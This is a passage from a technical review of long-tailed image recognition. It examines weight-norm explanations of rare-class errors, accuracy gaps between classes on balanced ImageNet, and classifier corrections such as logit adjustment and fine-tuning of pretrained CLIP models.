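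Their theoretical argument for partial collapse treats the error of a class with $n$ training images and spread $s$ as

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\gamma - a s}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \phi(s)/n}}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Spread brings features closer to the boundary, which costs $as$ of the margin $\gamma$. It also reduces $\phi(s)$, the uncertainty from having few examples. The second effect matters more when $n$ is small, so some spread helps only classes below a certain size. With $\gamma = a = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\phi(s) = e^{-5s}$, for example, that size is 15 images, and a spread of 0.15 lowers the error of a five-image class from 3.4 to 2.7 percent. The conclusion depends on the assumption that spread reduces uncertainty, which Hwang and colleagues take from earlier work and do not derive.

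### Are rare classes overfitted or underfitted?

Researchers disagree about whether networks overfit or underfit rare classes. Zhang, Li and Zhu cite work on both sides and argue that networks underfit them. Some of the work they cite has little to do with image recognition, including a paper on decision trees for healthcare data.

In the main experiment, a ResNet-32 was trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. Its feature vector had only two numbers, so that every image could be plotted as a point on a plane. In the training set, images of airplanes (the common class) and trucks (the rare class) both formed clusters. In the test set, the airplanes stayed tightly clustered but the trucks scattered.

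Both sides can cite this result. Overfitting normally produces tight training clusters and scattered test points. Zhang, Li and Zhu reply that the scattered test points show how little the network has learned about trucks in general. They call the truck cluster "useless" because the common classes occupy most of the plane, and training pushes the truck points away from those classes and into a leftover gap. On this view, the cluster forms without the network learning what trucks have in common.

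The experiment covers one network and does not change its features independently of the classifier. Plotting features on a plane also exaggerates crowding. Ten evenly spaced directions on a plane are 36 degrees apart, while ten directions in a space with enough dimensions can all be about 96 degrees apart. A modest shift in a truck's features is therefore more likely to move them into another class's region than it would be in an ordinary network.

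Zhang, Li and Zhu also plotted $e^{z_k}$ across the plane as an estimate of how the features of each class are distributed. The map had a sharp peak for airplanes and was much flatter for trucks, which they took as further evidence of underfitting. But the weight norm determines how quickly $e^{z_k}$ changes across the plane, so a class with a short weight vector gets a flat map however its features are distributed. The map therefore reflects the difference in norms they had already found and adds no independent evidence about features.

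Rare classes may well have poor features, but there is a more basic reason why short weight vectors do not show it. As in the earlier example, adding the same vector to every class's weight vector can make the rare class's vector the longer one without changing any prediction. If a short vector meant poorly learned features, the network would have learned more about the rare class after this change than before it. The results under Adam also count against the inference, since longer vectors for rare classes did not come with a lower balanced error there.

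In *Procrustean Training for Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye, Zhan and Chao (2021) propose that underfitting comes first and leads to overfitting, which could reconcile the two sides. They trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT with 5,000 images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. Early in training, the network assigned most images of the smallest class to larger classes. It reached nearly 100 percent training accuracy on that class only towards the end.

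Ye and colleagues argue that the late correction distorts the features. With two classes, the gradient on an image's features is $(p - y)\,w$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the common class and $y$ is 1 for common images and 0 for rare ones. When $p = 0.95$ for both a common and a rare image, the gradient is 19 times as large for the rare one. They suggest that these strong gradients push rare training images further than necessary, away from where the test images lie. In their two-dimensional experiment, with two classes of 5,000 images and two of 50, the training features of the rare classes were clearly separated from the test features of the same classes.

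To test the explanation, they slowed the learning of common classes. During training, they blended the intermediate features of each common image with those of another image, giving the other image at most half the weight, and kept the original label. Training accuracy then rose at more similar rates in common and rare classes, and the shift between training and test features shrank. This supports their explanation, but the blending also weakens the classifier's fit to common classes, as they point out, so the experiment does not hold the classifier fixed.

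The contraction experiment by Hwang and colleagues favours the overfitting explanation, since fitting rare training images more tightly lowered test accuracy on rare classes. Fang and colleagues found that repeating rare images helped under extreme imbalance, which suggests underfitting, but that repeating them enough to balance the classes was never best. Rare classes can evidently get too little or too much training, depending on the network and the training schedule.

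In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) estimate how long the early phase can last. They write the loss as $L = L_1 + L_0$, where $L_1$ comes from a majority group and $L_0$ from a minority, and prove that when $L_0$ is small enough, each solution for the full loss lies close to one that ignores the minority. Gradients between the two solutions are tiny, so training moves slowly from one to the other.

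One experiment trained a ResNet-18 on an image dataset in which the minority supplied about 3 percent of the examples. Training began with the majority alone and then continued with all the data. The weights then changed by only 0.6 percent of their overall length, but the change took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, more than five times the 90 epochs of the usual ImageNet-LT baseline. The delay may be shorter in ordinary training, which includes the minority from the start. The 469 epochs are also the time the weights took to settle, and accuracy on the minority may stop improving at a different point.

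## Accuracy gaps between classes on balanced ImageNet

If rare classes score badly because their weight vectors are short, classes with equally long vectors should score about the same. This is simple to test on balanced training data, where no class can gain a longer vector by being more frequent. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Classes Are Not Equal*, using the full ImageNet dataset, which has roughly a thousand training images per class. The weight norms were nearly equal, but accuracy still differed enormously between classes.

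### Equal class sizes, unequal accuracy

Their ResNet-50, trained for 300 epochs, recognised every test image of an ostrich but only eight of the 50 images (16 percent) of the class "screen". They ranked the classes by this network's accuracy and split them into equal thirds called Easy, Medium and Hard. The table also includes CLIP, which classifies ImageNet images without training on ImageNet labels, and for which they ranked the classes separately.

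| Network | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 77.8 | 100 | 16 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 79.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 83.6 | 100 | 20 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 59.8 | 100 | 0 |

Ranking classes by their own scores exaggerates the differences somewhat. With 50 test images, a class with a true accuracy of 78 percent typically scores about six points too high or too low. If all 1,000 classes had that true accuracy, sorting them by score would still produce a gap of about 13 points between the top and bottom thirds. The measured gap for ResNet-50 was 33.7 points. Chance would also almost never bring a class with 78 percent true accuracy down to 16 percent, so most of the disparity is real.

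The gap also appears on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-50 trained on 500 images per class scored 98 percent on its best class and 51 percent on its worst. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) had already found that different networks do badly on much the same classes, such as cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and attributed this to the data more than to the network or optimiser.

*Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found less agreement between networks. Across all pairs of 11 pretrained networks, on average 31 percent of the ImageNet classes differed by more than 100 places between the two networks' accuracy rankings. Near the middle of the ranking, however, 100 places correspond to only about four points of accuracy, or two test images. The networks may therefore agree about which classes are very easy or very hard and still order the rest differently.

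### Norms and angles

Cui and colleagues plotted the classifier's weight norms with the classes sorted by accuracy. On balanced ImageNet, the plot was level from the easiest class to the hardest. *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Cui paper, also shows nearly equal norms for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

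On ImageNet-LT, Cui and colleagues found, as others had, that the classifier weight norms of a ResNet-50 rose with both class frequency and class accuracy. Retraining the classifier with equal sampling evened out the norms and improved accuracy on rare classes. The network trained on balanced ImageNet removes frequency as a possible common cause of differences in norm and accuracy, and comes close to comparing classes of the same size, which the long-tailed studies did not do. Its norms hardly varied across classes, while accuracy ranged from 16 to 100 percent.

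Hard classes could still suffer if their weight vectors pointed too close to those of other classes. To test this, Cui and colleagues computed the average cosine between each class's weight vector and those of all $C$ classes:

$$\mathrm{CMA}(i) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{w_i^\top w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|} .$$

Most hard classes had a smaller average cosine than easy ones, and therefore larger angles to the other classes. Cui and colleagues suggest that when two classes look alike, the loss pushes their weight vectors apart but fails to separate their features. (Zhu and colleagues describe the same result the other way round, with larger angles for easy classes, which doesn't match the original text.)

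This result is weaker than it looks. The plotted averages lie between roughly −0.005 and 0.005, which puts the corresponding angles within about a third of a degree of 90. Under gradient descent with weight decay, the weight vectors end up summing to almost zero. If their norms are also equal, the average cosine must be close to zero for every class, however close a class is to the nearest other class. Confusion between similar classes depends more on that nearest class than on the average. In one of the networks Zhu and colleagues trained, the smallest angle between any two weight vectors was 58.4 degrees after ordinary training, far below 90.

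Cui and colleagues ran two further experiments without a learned classifier. In one, they kept the trained features and classified each test image by a vote among its 20 nearest training images. In the other, they trained networks with the classifier fixed as a simplex equiangular tight frame, whose weight vectors have equal norms and equal pairwise angles. Accuracy remained very uneven across classes in both. They concluded that the disparity comes from problematic features, not a biased classifier.

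These results appear only in a plot, without exact numbers, so we can't tell whether the disparity shrank. The nearest-neighbour vote also relies on ImageNet's labels, both for the training images and for scoring the test images. If the labels are ambiguous, accuracy will be uneven however good the features are.

### Where the wrong predictions go

Cui and colleagues then asked which classes attract the wrong predictions. For each class, they added up the probability that the network gives it on images of other classes, and called this total the prediction bias. They also showed how it relates to class size. If class $c$ has $n_c$ training images and $p_c(x_i)$ is its probability on image $i$, then at the end of training

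$$\underbrace{\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} p_c(x_i)}_{\text{true-positive mass}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i:\,y_i \neq c} p_c(x_i)}_{\text{false-positive mass}} \;=\; n_c .$$

This equation holds because the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's bias term is the left side minus the right side, and that derivative must be zero once training has converged. The equation is exact only if the classifier has bias terms and weight decay does not act on them.

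Suppose two classes have 1,000 training images each, and the network gives the easy one an average probability of 0.95 on its own images and the hard one 0.60. Their true-positive masses are 950 and 600, so images of other classes must contribute 50 to the easy class and 400 to the hard one. On balanced data, classes with low accuracy therefore receive more wrong predictions. Cui and colleagues observed this on ImageNet. Predictions for images of Easy classes showed little bias, while those for images of Hard classes leaned clearly towards other Hard classes, so most of the confusion was among the Hard classes.

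On ImageNet-LT, wrong predictions leaned towards the frequent classes, which are the accurate ones, whether the image belonged to a Many, Medium or Few class. The identity allows this because $n_c$ varies between classes. A class with 1,280 training images and an average probability of 0.9 on them has a true-positive mass of 1,152, and another 128 comes from images of other classes. A class with five training images can't have a total mass of more than five.

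Cui and colleagues go further and argue that false positives overwhelm the learning of hard classes and so cause their low accuracy. The identity doesn't support this causal claim because it describes only the end of training. It would also hold if the network couldn't recognise a class for some other reason and the false-positive mass made up the difference.

A network trained on balanced data has no overall preference for easy classes. Every class receives the same total probability, but hard classes receive more of theirs from images of other classes. Correcting for class frequency therefore has no overall bias to remove here, although it does remove one on long-tailed data.

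### Ambiguous labels and varied images

Some of the gap comes from the labels. ImageNet gives each image one label, but objects such as keyboards and monitors often appear together. When Cui and colleagues scored their network with ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled test set that allows several correct answers per image, accuracy on the worst class rose from 16 to 45 percent. The best class stayed at 100 percent, so relabelling closed about a third of the gap between the two.

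Much of the rest may come from how varied a class is. Ostriches, macaws and trilobites are easy and usually appear in simple scenes. Velvet is hard because the class includes bags as well as clothes for people and pets. The features of hard classes also varied more around their class means. Cui and colleagues call this an imbalance of diversity, in which a thousand images cover a varied class more thinly than a uniform one. A varied class with many images would then resemble a rare class in that its training images leave much of the class uncovered.

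*Information Density Imbalance in Visual Object Detection* (2026) lists separate studies that found significant correlations between a class's accuracy and the volume, curvature and intrinsic dimension of its features. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

Kaushik and colleagues explain why spread should matter with a model of two classes. The features of each class have a normal distribution, with means $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, and a linear classifier has the weight vector $\hat\theta$. The error of class $y$ is

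$$Q\!\left(\frac{\hat\theta^\top \theta^*}{\sqrt{\hat\theta^\top \Sigma_y\, \hat\theta}}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the same normal tail probability as before. The numerator is the same for both classes, so with a fixed classifier any difference in error comes from how widely each class spreads across the boundary. If the mean of one class lies two standard deviations from the boundary, its error is 2.3 percent. Quadrupling all the eigenvalues of the other class's covariance matrix doubles its standard deviation, and its error becomes 15.9 percent. No weight norm enters into the difference.

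Kaushik and colleagues then measured the eigenvalues for each ImageNet class in the 11 pretrained networks. Classes with larger eigenvalues had lower accuracy. The correlation averaged −0.69 for the best-matching eigenvalue in each network and −0.68 for a scale factor fitted to all the eigenvalues. A correlation of that size accounts for almost half of the variation in accuracy between classes. Networks whose eigenvalues differed more between classes also had larger accuracy differences, with a correlation of 0.90, though this is based on only 11 networks. They call spread one of the factors behind class disparity and leave open how training produces it.

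Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Curvature-Balanced Feature Manifold Learning for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied the curvature of each class's features. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, classes with more curved features had lower accuracy, and this correlation strengthened during training. With only ten classes in each dataset, such a correlation could easily arise by chance. Their experiments penalizing curvature give more direct evidence. On balanced ImageNet, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.0 to 76.8 percent. On ImageNet-LT, it raised accuracy on Few classes from 7.7 to 19.5 percent and lowered accuracy on Many classes only from 65.9 to 65.1 percent.

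The gain on rare classes is probably smaller than that. Ma and colleagues say they trained their network for 200 epochs, but their baseline matches the results of Kang and colleagues in every group, and Kang's network trained for only 90. An ordinary network that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained for 200 epochs reached 12.0 percent on Few classes. The penalty also acts while the classifier is learning, so the weight vectors may have changed along with the features.

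### Attempts to reduce the disparity

If features are the main problem on balanced data, correcting the classifier should help little. Cui and colleagues tried two losses designed for long-tailed data, the logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues and the class-balanced loss. Since all classes were equally frequent, they replaced class frequency with the average probability the network gives to the correct class, which treats hard classes as if they were rare. They also tested stronger data augmentation and masked pretraining, in which a network first learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

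| Network | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Baseline | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 77.8 | 33.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Logit-adjusted loss | 91.7 | 79.8 | 61.4 | 77.6 | 30.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Class-balanced loss | 91.6 | 79.6 | 61.3 | 77.5 | 30.3 |
| ViT-B | From scratch, 300 epochs | 94.3 | 84.3 | 64.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| ViT-B | Pretraining only | 94.0 | 84.1 | 64.2 | 80.8 | 29.8 |
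| ViT-B | Pretraining and three augmentations | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 83.6 | 26.5 |

The two losses raised accuracy on Hard classes by about two points but lowered it on the other two groups, and overall accuracy fell slightly. On ImageNet-LT, rescaling the weight vectors had raised overall accuracy by five points. We would expect this difference if the balanced network does not wrongly favor some classes, but the correction was also much weaker. Two classes with average probabilities of 0.90 and 0.45 differ by an offset of only 0.7, compared with 5.5 between the largest and smallest classes of ImageNet-LT.

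The augmentations improved accuracy in all three groups. Hard classes gained the most in percentage points, 4.7 compared with 1.4 for Easy ones, which Cui and colleagues take as an improvement in fairness. But Easy classes had little room to improve, and their error fell by a larger proportion. It fell 23 percent, from 6.0 to 4.6 percent, while that of Hard classes fell 13 percent, from 35.8 to 31.1 percent.

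The group averages also hide losses in individual classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examined the ImageNet classes that strong augmentation affects most. About 53 percent of the confusions were between closely related categories, 21 percent between objects that appear together, 16 percent between classes with ambiguous labels, and 10 percent between unrelated classes.

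Pretraining made a larger difference on small datasets. In the supplement to *Classes Are Not Equal*, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on photographs of aircraft scored 9.0 percent on its worst class and 91.2 percent on its best. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet raised these to 39.3 and 100 percent. Better features can therefore greatly improve accuracy on the hardest classes, but a large gap can remain.

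A larger survey, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), supports the benefit of pretraining. It scored 326 ImageNet networks on class balance, with higher scores when accuracy and confidence varied less between classes. More accurate networks generally scored higher. Networks trained first without labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet averaged 0.81, compared with 0.79 for ordinary networks and 0.90 for models trained on images and text.

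That last figure seems to contradict CLIP's 51-point gap between Easy and Hard classes. The score is the geometric mean of two parts, one for accuracy and one for confidence. If a model's confidence were identical for every class, it could score 0.90 with a standard deviation of 19 points in class accuracy. High scores for such models may therefore reflect their confidence more than their accuracy.

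Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling*, removed the easiest training images from easy classes and added images to hard ones. Copying existing images or using SMOTE to blend them made almost no difference. Adding new images generated by a diffusion model reduced the gap between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. Choosing the hardest generated images nearly doubled the benefit compared with choosing at random.

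Extra copies make a class more frequent without showing the network anything new. In the long-tailed studies, classes that appeared more often in training had larger weight norms, so the copies probably lengthened the weight vectors of hard classes. Pukowski and Osmani did not measure norms, but if the vectors did grow, the extra length helped little.

Zhu and colleagues tried to reduce the disparity through the loss. Their method, margin regularisation, divides the logits of each training image by a constant that depends on its class:

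$$\gamma_y \propto \big(\|\mu_y\|^2 + s_y^2\big)^{1/3} ,$$

where $\mu_y$ is the mean feature of the class and $s_y^2$ is the average squared distance from it. A larger constant means that the correct logit must exceed the others by more to reach the same loss, so classes with widely spread features have to achieve larger margins. A second term in the loss pulls features of the same class together if they are too far apart.

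The constants come from minimising an upper bound on the error rate. But with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, the bound is far above 100 percent for any margin the network could achieve, so although it motivates the method, it can't explain the accuracy of any class.

The method improved accuracy in every group. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on ImageNet gained 3.3 points on Hard classes, from 52.6 to 55.9 percent, and 1.4 points on Easy ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 35.9 to 34.0 points. On CIFAR-100, the class-specific constants alone raised Hard accuracy by 3.7 points, the term for compact features alone raised it by 2.1, and the two together raised it by 5.2. Using the same constant for every class did not help.

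One result suggests that the classifier contributes to the accuracy gap even on balanced data. Zhu and colleagues froze the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. Using class-specific constants raised accuracy from 50.7 to 52.7 percent on the Hard group and from 89.0 to 89.6 percent on the Easy group. An ordinary classifier had therefore missed some information in the features, though the gain is small compared with the 38-point gap between the two groups.

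### The fourth test

The last of the four tests for the weight-norm account was whether classes with equal norms have similar accuracy. On balanced ImageNet they clearly do not, so unequal norms are not necessary for unequal accuracy. Unequal norms could still widen accuracy gaps when they occur, and Cui and colleagues say that a biased classifier can make disparities worse on long-tailed data.

The 84-point gap between the best and worst classes on balanced ImageNet is also not directly comparable to the 58.2-point gap between common and rare classes on ImageNet-LT. The first is between two extreme classes, while the second is between averages over 391 and 136 classes, in which differences in difficulty largely cancel. Judging by the Easy and Hard groups, class accuracies on balanced ImageNet have a standard deviation of about 15 points. If difficulty were unrelated to which classes became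 rare in ImageNet-LT, it would typically create a difference of only one or two points between the Many and Few groups.

Class difficulty therefore cannot replace weight norms as an explanation of the accuracy gap between common and rare classes on ImageNet-LT. It could matter more in naturally imbalanced data such as iNaturalist, because a species that is hard to photograph may be both rare in the dataset and hard to recognise.

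Zhu and colleagues combined the two kinds of correction on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100. They grouped the classes into thirds by accuracy, not by class size.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.6 | 38.9 | 5.4 | 37.7 |
| Logit adjustment | 66.9 | 43.9 | 15.6 | 41.9 |
| Logit adjustment and margin regularisation | 68.1 | 46.3 | 18.9 | 44.2 |

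Correcting for frequency raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, five times the gain from the similar loss function on balanced ImageNet. Margin regularisation added another 3.3 points and recovered some of the accuracy lost on Easy classes. The datasets and networks differ, but the results suggest that classes would differ in accuracy even with balanced training, and that long-tailed training adds a preference for common classes.

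A fairer version of the fourth test would hold the norms equal while keeping the data long-tailed. Hasegawa and Sato did this on ImageNet-LT with a fixed classifier, and the accuracy gap between Many and Few classes hardly narrowed. This result is stronger evidence against the weight-norm account than the disparity on balanced ImageNet, because it directly compares common and rare classes.

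## What rebalancing only the classifier can and cannot fix

Correcting only the classifier takes little compute. Terven and colleagues retrained about two million classifier weights on ImageNet-LT in 2.8 hours. On both ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, the second stage took 7 to 9 percent as long as the first. Rescaling the weight vectors and logit adjustment need even less compute, since each has a single constant to tune. The finished network runs as fast as before and its features stay the same, which helps if those features took a lot of compute to train or have already passed validation.

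Rebalancing the classifier alone can raise accuracy on rare classes only to the extent that the features distinguish them from other classes, and it usually lowers accuracy on common ones. If the network computes identical features for a photo of a leopard and a photo of a cat, any classifier using those features will give both photos the same label.

### Where a fixed offset fails

Logit adjustment can fail even when the features of two images differ. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a made-up network that has seen many cats and few leopards. For a distant, half-hidden leopard, the network gives cat a probability of 70 percent and leopard 30 percent, so the cat's logit is higher by $\ln(70/30) = 0.85$. For a real cat, it gives 67 and 33 percent, a difference of 0.71. An offset in favour of leopards would have to exceed 0.85 to correct the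 first image and stay below 0.71 to keep the second one right, so no fixed offset works for both.

One experiment tested how much this matters in practice by re-ranking the ten highest-scoring classes for each image, using networks whose classifiers had been retrained on balanced samples. One method learned a separate offset for each class from held-out images. Another added a term that depends on the rival classes in the top ten and how close their scores are. The table counts only images whose true class was in the top ten, so the figures are higher than ordinary accuracy. "Rare" means the 80 percent of classes with the fewest images.

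| Correction | ImageNet-LT: all | Rare | Common | Places-LT: all | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 47.4 | 76.7 | 44.7 | 46.3 | 37.9 |
| Logit adjustment | 61.5 | 59.5 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 47.9 | 30.4 |
| Norm rescaling | 60.5 | 58.1 | 68.2 | 19.7 | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Learned offsets | 61.8 | 59.9 | 67.8 | 45.1 | 46.9 | 37.4 |
| Offsets and rival term | 62.0 | 60.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 48.2 | 34.1 |

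The rival term added at most 0.4 points overall on these two datasets. Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that the term adds little, but not their stronger conclusion that a fixed offset can correct most ranking errors on the image benchmarks. On ImageNet-LT, the learned offsets lifted the true class above its strongest rival in only 34 percent of the images the network had misclassified. The rival term uses scores, ranks, class frequencies and the similarity of class names, so it cannot recover information that is in the features but not in the scores.

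On Places-LT, the retrained classifier was already more accurate on rare classes than on common ones, so it had little bias toward common classes left to remove. Norm rescaling then cut accuracy by more than half and reduced accuracy on common classes to zero. A rescaling strength near zero would have changed almost nothing, so the search for the best strength presumably did not include such values. Rescaling a classifier is therefore risky without first checking that it favours common classes.

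### Choosing a correction

The experiments in earlier sections suggest an order in which to check possible causes of the accuracy gap. These checks need a validation set with equal numbers of images per class, separate from the final test set.

1. Compare accuracy on training and validation images for the Many, Medium and Few classes. Low training accuracy on rare classes means that the network has not fitted them. High training accuracy with low validation accuracy points to features that shift between training and new images, or to a classifier fitted to too few examples.
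2. Freeze the features and fit a new linear classifier on plentiful, balanced data. Its accuracy on the Few classes estimates the ceiling for any linear correction. If such data don't exist, collecting extra images for a sample of rare classes gives a rough estimate.
3. Subtract the average weight vector from every class's vector and plot the remaining norms against class size. If the norms rise with class size, try rescaling these centred vectors. If they don't, as can happen with Adam, use logit adjustment, because rescaling could shorten the vectors of rare classes.
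4. If accuracy on rare classes is still well below the ceiling, retrain the classifier, since some weight vectors may point in the wrong direction.
5. If the ceiling itself is low, improve the features or collect more images.

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* reports that, on ImageNet-LT, tail classes had higher training error than head classes and also lost more accuracy between training and test images.

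The third step is the least certain. Hasegawa and Sato got almost the same accuracy from offsets as from rescaling on ImageNet-LT, so the plot is mainly useful for ruling out a rescaling that would hurt. Both corrections take minutes to try on validation images, and the one that scores better there is the one to use.

How much rebalancing helps a class may depend more on its number of images than on its share of the data. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) found that the absolute size of a class predicted how much reweighting helped in networks that identify cell types. A class with 500 images in a huge dataset may then respond well to rebalancing, while one with five images in a small dataset may not, even if both have the same share.

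Some methods change the whole network, not just its classifier. For example, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing*, add a small trainable component to the network's weights to give rare classes more of its capacity. They report better accuracy on rare classes without making the network larger at inference.

### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a network trained with Adam on 100 classes, of which 40 are Many, 40 Medium and 20 Few. Its centred weight norms show no trend with class size.

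| Invented results | Many | Medium | Few | Overall | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, training images | 96 | 93 | 90 | 93.6 | 6 |
| Joint training, test images | 70 | 42 | 12 | 47.2 | 58 |
| Norm rescaling | 69 | 43 | 15 | 47.8 | 54 |
| Logit adjustment | 65 | 48 | 27 | 50.6 | 38 |
| Classifier retrained on the same images | 64 | 50 | 32 | 52.0 | 32 |
| Classifier fitted on plentiful balanced data | 68 | 57 | 44 | 58.8 | 24 |

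The network recognises 90 percent of its training images from Few classes but only 12 percent of the test images, so it has fitted the rare classes without generalising. Because the norms are flat, rescaling them should achieve little, and it adds only three points on Few classes. Logit adjustment adds 15 points. Retraining the classifier adds another five, which suggests that some weight directions were wrong.

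Accuracy on Few classes starts 58 points below accuracy on Many classes. Retraining the classifier recovers 20 of those points, and a classifier trained on enough data would recover another 12. No linear classifier on these features can recover the remaining 26. The best next step is therefore to collect more images of rare classes, which would help fit the classifier and could also improve the features.

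Whether to use the retrained classifier also depends on how often each class appears in deployment. Suppose 90 percent of the images come from Many classes, 9 percent from Medium and 1 percent from Few. Retraining then lowers the share of correct predictions from 66.9 to 62.4 percent, although it raises balanced accuracy by almost five points. Retraining may still be worthwhile if the rare classes are dangerous diseases, but not if all mistakes are equally serious.

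### Fine-tuning pretrained models

One way to get better features is to start from a pretrained model such as CLIP, which can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text that names each class. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) reports that this gives 67.9 percent accuracy on the head classes of ImageNet-LT and 66.0 percent on the tail classes. Training a classifier on CLIP's frozen features raised head accuracy to 76.6 percent but tail accuracy only to 67.2 percent.

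*LIFT+* reports that fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights raised accuracy on common classes but lowered it on rare ones, even with a logit-adjusted loss. Overall accuracy was 72.9 percent on ImageNet-LT and 46.4 percent on Places-LT, compared with 73.5 and 48.5 percent when only the classifier was trained.

Shi and colleagues trace the failure to an assumption behind logit adjustment. The method assumes that images of a class have the same distribution in training and in use. If they don't, the right score for a balanced test set is

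$$\ln P_s(y \mid x) - \ln P_s(y) - \ln \zeta_y(x), \qquad \zeta_y(x) = \frac{P_s(x \mid y)}{P_t(x \mid y)},$$

where $s$ stands for the training data and $t$ for the test data. Logit adjustment leaves out the last term. Suppose that fine-tuning packs the training features of a rare class into a tight cluster, and a test image of that class falls outside it, where the training features are only a twentieth as dense as the test features. Then $\zeta_y(x) = 0.05$, and logit adjustment leaves the score of the correct class 3.0 too low. The error differs from image to image, so a larger fixed offset cannot repair it.

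The measurements fit this explanation. Full fine-tuning made the features of different classes almost perpendicular, which should help a classifier, but the distances between features within tail classes no longer matched between training and test images. Updating only a small, arbitrarily chosen part of the weights, between 0.1 and 2 percent, kept these distances consistent. It also matched the head accuracy of full fine-tuning and raised tail accuracy above it. Because the experiment changes the features under the same kind of loss, it is good evidence that features damaged by fine-tuning can lower tail accuracy.

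LIFT adds small trainable modules to CLIP and scores classes by cosine similarity, so weight norms do not affect the scores. It reaches 80.2 percent on the Many classes of ImageNet-LT and 71.5 percent on the Few classes, a gap of 8.7 points. On Places-LT, the gap is 0.8 points. CLIP had probably seen many pictures of the Few classes during pretraining, so they were rare only in the fine-tuning data. LIFT's success is therefore due as much to more data as to better fine-tuning.

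*LT-Soups* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP while varying both the ratio between class sizes (the imbalance factor) and the proportion of head to tail classes, and found that the two jointly affect accuracy. A method tuned on one benchmark may therefore do less well on data with the same imbalance factor but many more tail classes.

### Imbalance inherited from pretraining

The pretraining data are long-tailed too. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) call this inherited imbalance "parameter imbalance" and distinguish it from the imbalance in the new data. They could not count the classes in CLIP's pretraining data, so they searched for the class offsets that best corrected CLIP's predictions on balanced images and treated these as estimates of class frequency.

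After fine-tuning with ordinary cross-entropy, accuracy depended strongly on class size in the new data. Logit adjustment removed most of that dependence, but accuracy remained low for classes with a low estimated frequency in pretraining, and was lowest for classes that were rare in both datasets. When Chen and colleagues included both sets of frequencies in the training loss, Few accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 72.0 percent, only slightly above LIFT's 71.5.

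The frequency estimates come from CLIP's own predictions, so a class that is hard to recognise or has an ambiguous name may look rare even if the pretraining data contained many examples of it. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how often each ImageNet class appears in the 400 million captions used for pretraining. Accuracy without fine-tuning rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that count. Showing rare concepts more often during pretraining improved accuracy on them with almost no loss on common ones, so inherited imbalance does seem to be real.

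Chen and colleagues also tested the features separately from the classifier. They classified each test image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in a balanced set of images.

| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, cross-entropy | 74.6 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet-LT, logit-adjusted loss | 74.4 | 70.4 | 66.4 |
| Places-LT, cross-entropy | 44.5 | 46.0 | 47.9 |
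| Places-LT, logit-adjusted loss | 44.1 | 46.2 | 48.8 |

Logit adjustment barely changed the features, so its benefit must come mostly from the classifier. On features trained with logit adjustment, the neighbour vote left a gap of 8.0 points on ImageNet-LT, close to LIFT's 8.7. The vote uses equal numbers of images per class, so most of the gap that remains after fine-tuning probably comes from the features. However, a linear classifier fitted on balanced data might do better than the nearest-neighbour vote.

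Their remedy combines the outputs of three fine-tuned models that were pretrained on different data. On ImageNet-LT, it raised accuracy from 71.5 to 75.0 percent on rare classes (the "Few" group) and from 80.3 to 82.2 percent on common classes (the "Many" group). Combining several models usually improves accuracy anyway, so the gain is only weak support for their explanation.

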